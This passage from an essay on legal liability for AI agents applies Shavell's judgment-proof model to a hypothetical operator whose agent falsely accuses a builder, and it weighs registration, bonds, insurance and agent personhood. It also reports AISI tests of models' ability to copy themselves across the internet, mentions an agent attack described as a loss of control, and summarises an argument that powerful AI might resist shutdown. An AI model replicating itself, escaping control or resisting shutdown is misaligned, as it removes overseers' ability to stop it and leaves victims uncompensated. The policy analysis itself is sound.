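The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves across the internet. The tasks include passing an identity check at a financial service and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of its 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at the early steps of getting money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and stay there.

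AISI adds that these models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. Its tests are simplified, and it uses simulated payment firms and cloud companies where it can. A simulated identity check may be much easier to pass than a bank's. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI had also found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

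Those results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a serious loss of control, but California still had a company to sue. Agents that nobody can shut down are probably some way off, but agents whose operators are anonymous or have no money are already possible with existing technology.

### The judgment-proof problem

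A person is judgment-proof if they have too little money to pay the damages a court could award. This is bad for victims after an accident, and the economist Steven Shavell showed that it also makes accidents more likely, because people take less care when they have little to lose. In his paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

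In a simple version of his model, a party chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, to make this total as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*H*, *A*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of causing harm, which falls as the party takes more care, *H* is the size of the harm, *A* is the party's assets, and min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the two. The best choice for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) · *H* instead, because the victim suffers the whole harm however much the party can pay.

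For Owen's website, *H* is $10,000 and *A* is $50. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance each year of falsely accusing somebody, and a $200 subscription to court records would cut this to 1%.

For society, the subscription reduces expected harm from $1,000 to $100, a saving of $900 for $200. For Owen, it reduces the expected loss from $5 to 50 cents, a saving of $4.50. He won't buy it. The agent couldn't buy it either, with only $50 in its wallet. (Shavell avoids that complication by treating care as effort rather than money.)

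Owen also has too much reason to run the website at all. Even with the subscription, the site costs society $300 a year ($200 for the fee and $100 in expected harm), so it is worth running only if it produces at least $300 of benefit. But Owen expects to lose only $5 if he skips the subscription, so he will run the site even for a profit of $6.

Being hard to find has much the same effect as being poor. The table includes what Owen himself could lose and excludes the agent's wallet.

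| Owen's assets | Chance that Reeve finds him | What the precaution saves Owen | Does he pay $200 for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100% | $4.50 | No |
| $5,000 | 100% | $450 | Yes |
| $50,000 | 1% | $9 | No |
| $50,000 | 100% | $900 | Yes |

If Reeve is certain to find Owen, the subscription is worth buying only if Owen has at least about $2,200 in assets. If Owen has plenty of money, it is worth buying only if Reeve has at least about a 22% chance of finding him.

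Some people would be more careful than the model predicts, and would check the court records because they don't want to ruin a stranger's business. The model may also poorly predict how an agent would respond to a penalty. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that we can't be sure what AI agents are optimising. Taking money from an agent's wallet won't necessarily make the agent more careful, so a remedy should give the people around it a reason to take care.

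### Registration

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, called for agents to be registered by law almost two years before iLands opened. *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield, 2024) proposes that anyone doing business with an agent should have to check its registration, as employers and banks check people's identities. A named person or business could also be legally responsible for each agent. American states already require something similar of companies from other states, which usually have to name someone local whom a customer can sue.

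Registration would solve the problem of rich operators who hide. If Owen has $50,000 and Reeve can find him, the precaution saves Owen $900 instead of $9, so he buys it. But if Owen has only $50, he can't pay Reeve even if Reeve finds him.

The scheme also depends on other people refusing to deal with unregistered agents. A client could refuse to buy a research brief from one, but anybody can read Owen's website without buying anything, so the advertising company that pays him would have to check his registration. An agent like Rathbun, which published its attack without selling anything, might never deal with anyone who has a duty to check.

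Hadfield doubts that finding the operator would be enough. Courts usually hold people responsible for what they should have foreseen, and she expects agents to do things their operators couldn't have predicted. She argues that if we want operators to pay for those things too, we need clear laws that require it.

### Strict liability for operators

Such a law could make operators strictly liable, so that Owen would owe Reeve $10,000 even if he had taken every reasonable precaution. Reeve wouldn't have to prove carelessness, which helps when the evidence is in logs that Owen controls. An operator with enough money would pay the full cost of the agent's mistakes.

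Shavell found that ordinary negligence law gives people with few assets a slightly better reason to be careful than strict liability does. Under strict liability, the $200 subscription removes nine-tenths of Owen's expected liability, so it is worth buying once he has about $2,200. Under negligence, it removes all of his expected liability, because a careful person owes nothing, so it is worth buying once he has $2,000. The choice of rule makes no difference if Owen has only $50. The difference is small here even when he has more, and under negligence Reeve would get nothing if Owen was careful but his agent still made a mistake.

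Shavell also mentions criminal penalties, because the threat of prison can influence someone with no money. But prison is expensive for society and would be far too harsh a response to most bad background checks.

### A bond or minimum capital

The law could require Owen to post a bond before his agent starts work. With a $10,000 bond, the subscription saves him $900 and Reeve gets paid in full. A $2,500 bond would still give Owen enough reason to buy the subscription, but Reeve would recover only a quarter of his loss.

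A bond can also work without registration. Reeve could claim against the deposit without learning who Owen is, as long as a court or arbitrator could order the payment. This would suit operators who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

But a large bond also keeps out people who could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses, but whose expected losses are only about $100,000 because accidents are rare. A rule that requires the owner to have $2 million in assets to open the plant excludes some people who would willingly pay the $100,000. Shavell repeats the concern in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005).

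This would affect agents strongly. With the subscription, Owen's website causes expected harm of $100 a year, but the bond ties up $10,000. An average iLands agent costs 23 cents a day to run, or about $84 a year. Few people would deposit $10,000, more than a hundred times that yearly cost, so that an agent could sell jokes.

The size of the bond should therefore depend on the work. An agent that draws caricatures might need none, while one that publicly accuses people of crimes might need thousands of dollars. Somebody would have to set these amounts and check that the money was there. On the task market that Tenner described, the escrow accounts held only about half of the advertised rewards.

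One deposit also covers less of each person's loss if an agent hurts many people. If Owen's agent falsely accused five builders, and each lost $10,000, a $10,000 bond would pay them $2,000 each.

### Insurance

Insurance could let Owen pay the likely cost of his agent's mistakes without tying up $10,000. Full cover would cost $1,000 a year without the subscription and $100 with it, before adding the insurer's own costs and profit.

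If Owen has $50, he won't buy insurance voluntarily. Without it he expects to lose $5 a year, so nearly all of the premium would pay for protecting Reeve rather than him. The law would have to require it, as it usually does for drivers.

If the insurer can see whether Owen uses the court records, it charges him $900 less when he does. He buys the $200 subscription, and his total cost is $300, which is also what the website costs society. He will then run the site only if it is worth at least that much.

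If the insurer can't see what precautions Owen takes, it charges him the same premium with or without the subscription, so he has no reason to buy it. He wouldn't have bought it without insurance either. But an operator with $5,000 would have, and might stop once the insurer was covering the losses. Compulsory insurance can therefore make some people less careful, as Shavell warned, even though it ensures that their victims get paid.

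Insurers might find it easier to inspect agents than to inspect drivers. Before quoting a price, they could test Owen's agent on a thousand builders with common names and require it to save a link to a court record for each conviction. Owen could still switch to a cheaper model the day after passing the test, so insurers would need continuing access to reliable logs. They would also want to know who he was, which would provide some of the legal benefits of registration.

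Some operators would ignore the requirement, as some drivers do. Some American states have funds that compensate people injured by uninsured drivers, and a similar fund could help Reeve. A yearly levy of $1 on each of 80,000 agents would cover eight $10,000 claims. But the levy would give Owen no reason to be careful, and it would be hard to collect from people who run agents at home.

### The nearest party with money

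Another option is to make someone other than the injurer pay. Shavell explains that this reduces risk if that party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does.

A platform like iLands has plenty of control. PawLogic could stop its agents from publishing accusations of crime, or require proof of each one. If it had to pay Reeve, the precaution would save it $900 in expected liability, and it might be able to share one subscription among many agents. It would probably also check its users' identities and charge more for risky work. At present the law doesn't make a platform pay just because one of its users has no money.

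A start-up that runs a platform can also be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it owes. If 1,000 agents on a platform ran websites like Owen's without checking court records, they would cause an expected $1 million of harm a year. The law might need to require liable platforms to carry insurance. Otherwise, a platform's owners could take the profits in good years and let the company fail in a bad one.

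If Owen runs the agent on a rented server, the nearest parties with money are the hosting company and the model provider. Neither has much control over what he publishes, and the hosting company doesn't know whether Reeve has a conviction. If the law made the hosting company pay for all the harm its customers' agents caused, it would raise prices for everyone or ban agents. A more reasonable rule would make it pay only if it received a credible complaint and did nothing.

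Qu and colleagues suggest keeping people liable if they "materially enable or benefit from" an agent's deployment, especially if required safeguards are missing. This could apply to a developer who deliberately released an agent without a way to stop it. The proposal is also a good answer to the idea that nobody is responsible once an agent is beyond human control, because somebody chose to release it in that condition.

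### Suing the agent itself

Hadfield thinks we may eventually need to make agents themselves legally responsible. Corporations aren't human, but they can own assets, pay damages and obey court orders, and a customer can sue one without tracking down its shareholders. She would require agents to have enough assets to pay fines or damages. Qu and colleagues describe a similar limited legal status that would let a court fine an agent, order it to stop doing something, or require it to carry insurance, without giving the agent human-like rights.

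American company law may already allow something like this. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could form a limited liability company, write an agreement that puts software in charge of its decisions, and then resign, leaving a company with no human members. The company would be the legal person, and the software would in effect run it. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, warned that criminals would find such companies useful and that states competing for incorporation fees would have little reason to stop them. Some statutes dissolve a company that goes too long without members, so the method probably wouldn't work everywhere.

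Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue, for a different reason, that AI systems should have the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue. They are concerned about powerful future systems whose goals conflict with ours. Such a system may have good reason to resist people if they can switch it off or take everything it has. Letting it trade with people and keep what it earns would give it something to lose from a conflict.

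In Shavell's model, property rights could raise *A*. If an agent had kept $10,000 of its earnings and its goals depended on keeping them, the $200 precaution would save it $900. This argument is serious for the kind of system Salib and Goldstein have in mind, but much weaker for Razzlo, which has little to protect and whose operator could change its goal at any time.

The main objection is that operators could use an agent's legal status to avoid paying. Owen could take the advertising revenue each week, leave $50 in the wallet, and tell Reeve to sue the agent. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this danger, so they want courts to be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds and pursue the people behind it. Seizing the funds may be difficult because, by their own account, nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level.

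Several American states have rejected personhood for AI by statute, with Idaho doing so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A 2025 Ohio bill also proposed to bar AI systems from owning property and to hold their owners or users responsible for harm. Such laws wouldn't necessarily stop Bayern's method, because it gives legal status to a company rather than to the software.

If the agent owns almost nothing, making it a legal person helps Reeve very little. He could sue the agent, win $10,000 and collect $50. He would also get a public finding that the accusation was false, which might help him win back customers. But if the law held the agent responsible instead of Owen, Reeve would lose his claim against the only person who might one day have money. A bond or insurance would pay him whether or not the agent was a legal person.

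Owen can already get some of the same protection from an ordinary company. Shavell noted in 1986 that American states typically required no minimum capital to incorporate, so a company could already have as little as $50 in the bank. But company owners generally remain liable for their own carelessness, and courts sometimes make shareholders who have abused a company's separate status pay its debts. A law on AI personhood would need at least these protections for victims.

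If an agent has money, a simpler arrangement is to put that money in a trust. Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey, received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its wallet later held tokens worth millions of dollars. Ayrey considered putting its assets into a charitable trust, with a board of trustees to guide it, according to Hu and colleagues. A victim would then have people to sue and a fund to pay the damages, and no court would have to decide whether a chatbot is a person. This wouldn't help Reeve, because $50 is too little to justify setting up a trust.
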